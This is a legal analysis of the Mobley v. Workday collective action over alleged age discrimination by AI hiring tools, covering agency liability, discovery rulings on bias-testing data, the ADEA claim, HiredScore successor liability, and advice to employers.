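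One objection is that agency has to be judged job by job. *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang's 2026 essay in the *Stanford Law Review*, offers a possible answer. Chang argues that under ordinary agency law, agency depends on the employer's right to control its agent, even if the employer seldom uses that right. Employers keep that right because they can switch features off, override a result or cancel the contract. If Judge Lin agrees, she might be able to settle much of the agency question from Workday's standard contract terms. If she thinks it matters how heavily recruiters relied on the ratings, she may have to look at employers separately.

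The lack of evidence that Workday's AI assessed most members is a bigger threat to the group, because it affects whether they belong in the group at all. Each person's membership depends on an employer's record of that person's result. Lin could dismiss people without such a record and keep the rest, but if Workday is right about the overwhelming majority, few would be left.

The missing age analysis is a problem all the members share. By Lin's reasoning in May 2025, they could lose the whole case because of it, but that would not mean they should have sued individually. Workday can reply that at the second step the plaintiffs need evidence that its tools affected them in a similar way, and that an expert who did not study age cannot provide that evidence.

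The comparison of 112 employers with nearly 500 proves less than it seems to, because most applications are rejected with or without AI. Employers made about one offer for every 13 applications submitted through Workday Recruiting in 2024, based on the more than 356 million applications and 27 million offers that the plaintiffs cited from a Workday witness's testimony, Columbus' BIN 1230 reported. If a tool raised the rejection rate for older applicants from 92 to 95 percent, it would cut their offers by more than a third. Yet someone who applied once to an employer with the tool and once to an employer without it would still have about an 87 percent chance of getting no offer from either.

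To detect a difference like that, an expert would need to compare many older and younger applicants who went through the same feature. A few sworn statements from people who were mostly rejected don't allow that comparison. But the number of employers with the features turned off does weaken the inference Lin drew in 2024 from Mobley's hundred rejections. If about four in five of the employers in the plaintiffs' statements had none of the features turned on, a long run of rejections is weak evidence about the AI.

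### The evidence the plaintiffs could not get

The plaintiffs lack this evidence partly because of a May 29, 2026, ruling by Laurel Beeler, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case. The plaintiffs asked for Workday's bias-testing data and its customers' applicant data, but Beeler refused both requests, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

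Beeler held that attorney-client privilege protected the testing data. Workday had told her that its lawyers curated the data for legal advice, not business use, and that it had not given the data to a regulator. The plaintiffs argued that Workday had waived the privilege by publishing an "AI Fact Sheet" stating that it tests for bias. She disagreed because Workday had mentioned only that the tests existed.

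Accounts of this ruling differ on whether Workday had to hand over the historical data behind its bias audits. PYMNTS, summarizing an article by lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright, reports that it did. Both accounts could be right if Workday handed over the original records but not the selection its lawyers made for testing.

Parties have to produce only the applicant data they possess or control. Under Workday's contract, the customer "owns all right, title and interest to its Customer Content" (quoted in CDF Labor Law, 2026). The contract lets Workday produce a customer's data under a court order, but Beeler found that this did not give Workday a right to demand the data whenever it liked. A year earlier, Lin had cited the same kind of court-order exception as a reason that notifying applicants directly might be practical.

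That left the employers, some of which had responded to subpoenas by telling the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged the two sides to work the problem out. The plaintiffs are partly to blame for the gap. Lin noted in a January 2026 order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that they had sought customer data and bias testing from Workday in 2025 but never filed the further briefing Beeler asked for.

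The plaintiffs won part of the May dispute. Beeler ordered Workday to produce its EEO-1 reports, which give the government the race and sex of its staff, and its documents for the Labor Department office that oversees federal contractors. Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring, so she thought these documents could be relevant to whether it knew of possible disparities. EEO-1 reports do not cover age, so they are unlikely to help the group claiming age discrimination much.

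### Whether there is an age claim at all

The other major rulings of 2026 affect everyone in the age group, whichever tool assessed them. Workday argued that applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims under the ADEA, partly because Congress had tried and failed to amend the law to cover them, which implied that the law did not already cover them. In her March 6 ruling, Lin answered that the Supreme Court has rejected similar arguments, HR Dive reported.

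Workday also relied on *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to federal agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous laws. Workday argued that a 2017 ruling for applicants by a judge in Lin's district depended on such deference. Lin found that it did not, and that judges may still find an agency's reading persuasive after *Loper Bright*.

Some commentary overstates the importance of this ruling, and some understates it. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing complains that articles about the order don't make sense and sums up its effect as "not much, carry on." The ruling did only allow an existing claim to continue. But Bussing also calls Workday's arguments "sketchy," although the full Seventh and Eleventh Circuits had reached the conclusion Workday wanted.

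When Lin refused to allow an immediate appeal in early July, she noted that she had already provisionally certified the group, that the two sides were still exchanging evidence and that the plaintiffs had filed a new complaint, according to Mealey's. As a result, the two sides will argue over the group in March 2027 without a Ninth Circuit ruling on whether its members have a claim.

The plaintiffs have a partial fallback in California's employment discrimination law, which also covers age. On June 22, Lin let those claims proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, she also held that under this law Workday is directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. That makes it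 harder for Workday to argue, at least under California law, that everything depends on each employer's decision.

The fallback may be weaker for HiredScore because another company developed Spotlight and Fetch before Workday owned them. The plaintiffs may therefore have to show what Workday's California staff have done with the features since then.

### HiredScore before Workday owned it

The July 2025 order did not decide whether Workday is responsible for what HiredScore did before Workday bought it. Workday's list of employers was to cover September 24, 2020, to September 9, 2025, but Workday owned HiredScore for only about the last 16 months of that period.

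Successor liability means holding a buyer responsible for what a business did before the sale. In employment cases, federal courts generally ask whether the business continued much as before, whether the buyer knew of the claim and whether the seller can still provide a remedy. Chang cites *Bates v. Pacific Maritime Association* (1984), in which the Ninth Circuit held a later employer to a discrimination settlement that it had not originally signed.

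The plaintiffs could say that HiredScore kept its name, product and founder. But the obligation in *Bates* already existed when the new employer took over, whereas no court has found that HiredScore owed these applicants anything. The plaintiffs would first have to show that HiredScore was acting as an agent for employers before 2024. Workday's knowledge would also be disputed, because Workday knew that Mobley was suing over its own tools, which is not the same as knowing of a claim against HiredScore.

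How Workday bought HiredScore also matters. If it bought the company's shares, HiredScore may still exist as a separate company, and its liabilities would not automatically become Workday's. HiredScore is not a defendant.

The July order most clearly covers people who applied through Workday's own system after April 2024. It less clearly covers applicants whose employers used HiredScore with another company's system, or anyone HiredScore assessed before Workday bought it, even if they applied through a Workday page.

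Lin's August 2025 order required the list to include employers that had used Spotlight or Fetch, but set no separate start date for HiredScore. Read literally, the order could cover an employer that used Spotlight only in 2021. An applicant to that employer might pass the administrator's check and still have no claim against Workday.

### Buying an AI tool in the middle of a lawsuit

The order does not bind other courts, and its lesson for a company that buys an AI product while facing a lawsuit over its own is fairly narrow. The new product can enter the case at the notice stage if it does the same kind of work on the buyer's platform and the group is defined broadly enough. If Lin had defined the group as people whom CSM rated, HiredScore would have stayed out of the case. Plaintiffs therefore have good reason to define a group by what the software does, and defendants have good reason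 to ask for a definition that lists specific products.

Workday also agreed in August 2025 to acquire Paradox, which sells AI agents mainly to industries with front-line workers, HR Dive reported. Weeks earlier, it had acquired Flowise, which makes open-source software for building AI agents. Neither is in the case, and Workday's November filings list only CSM, Spotlight and Fetch as the challenged features.

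The plaintiffs could try to apply Lin's reasoning to Paradox if it assessed applicants on Workday's platform. But the employer list stopped in September 2025 and the deadline for joining passed in March 2026, so adding Paradox now would probably require another round of notice. The argument for including Flowise is weaker, because software for building agents does not necessarily assess anyone.

A company considering buying a business like HiredScore should find out which employers have used the product, when they started, and whose applicant system they used it with. It should also ask who tested the product for bias and why, because this may determine whether the results stay private. The purchase agreement can require the seller to cover claims from before the sale, but that only determines which company pays and would not stop an applicant from suing.

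### What lawyers tell employers

Mobley has not sued any employer, but employers hold much of the evidence. The contract term that kept applicant data from Workday also makes its customers the obvious parties to subpoena. Employers could ask for terms that specify who responds to a subpoena and who pays for the work. They also need to record which features they turned on and when, because this history may be hard to reconstruct five years later.

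Law firms' most common advice is to audit. Fisher Phillips tells employers to audit their vendors, and Bussing tells them to monitor their own hiring results by protected group, while admitting that "the problem with looking is that you may also find problems." Employers should also audit for age. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires bias audits by race and sex but not by age, so a tool could pass the required audit without being checked for the age discrimination that Mobley alleges.

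Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that the results stay private. The advice is reasonable, but Beeler's ruling does not guarantee that privacy. She found that Workday had shown more than just that its lawyers directed the testing, and a company that tests for business reasons or to satisfy a regulator may not get the same protection. Private results are also of limited use as a defense, because a company that relied on them in court would risk having to disclose them.

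Some lawyers also describe the case as further along than it is. Chang writes that Lin added HiredScore's features to "the certified class," and Fisher Phillips refers to "class members," but Lin has certified only a collective, and only preliminarily. Chang also says the collective combines about 1.1 billion applications, but that was Workday's count of all rejected applications, including ones the case doesn't cover.

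Employers still face risk even though federal agencies are pulling back from disparate impact cases, because applicants can bring these claims themselves, as Maynard Nexsen points out. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to cut back on such cases. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which had filed a brief supporting Mobley's position in 2024, has since made them a low priority.
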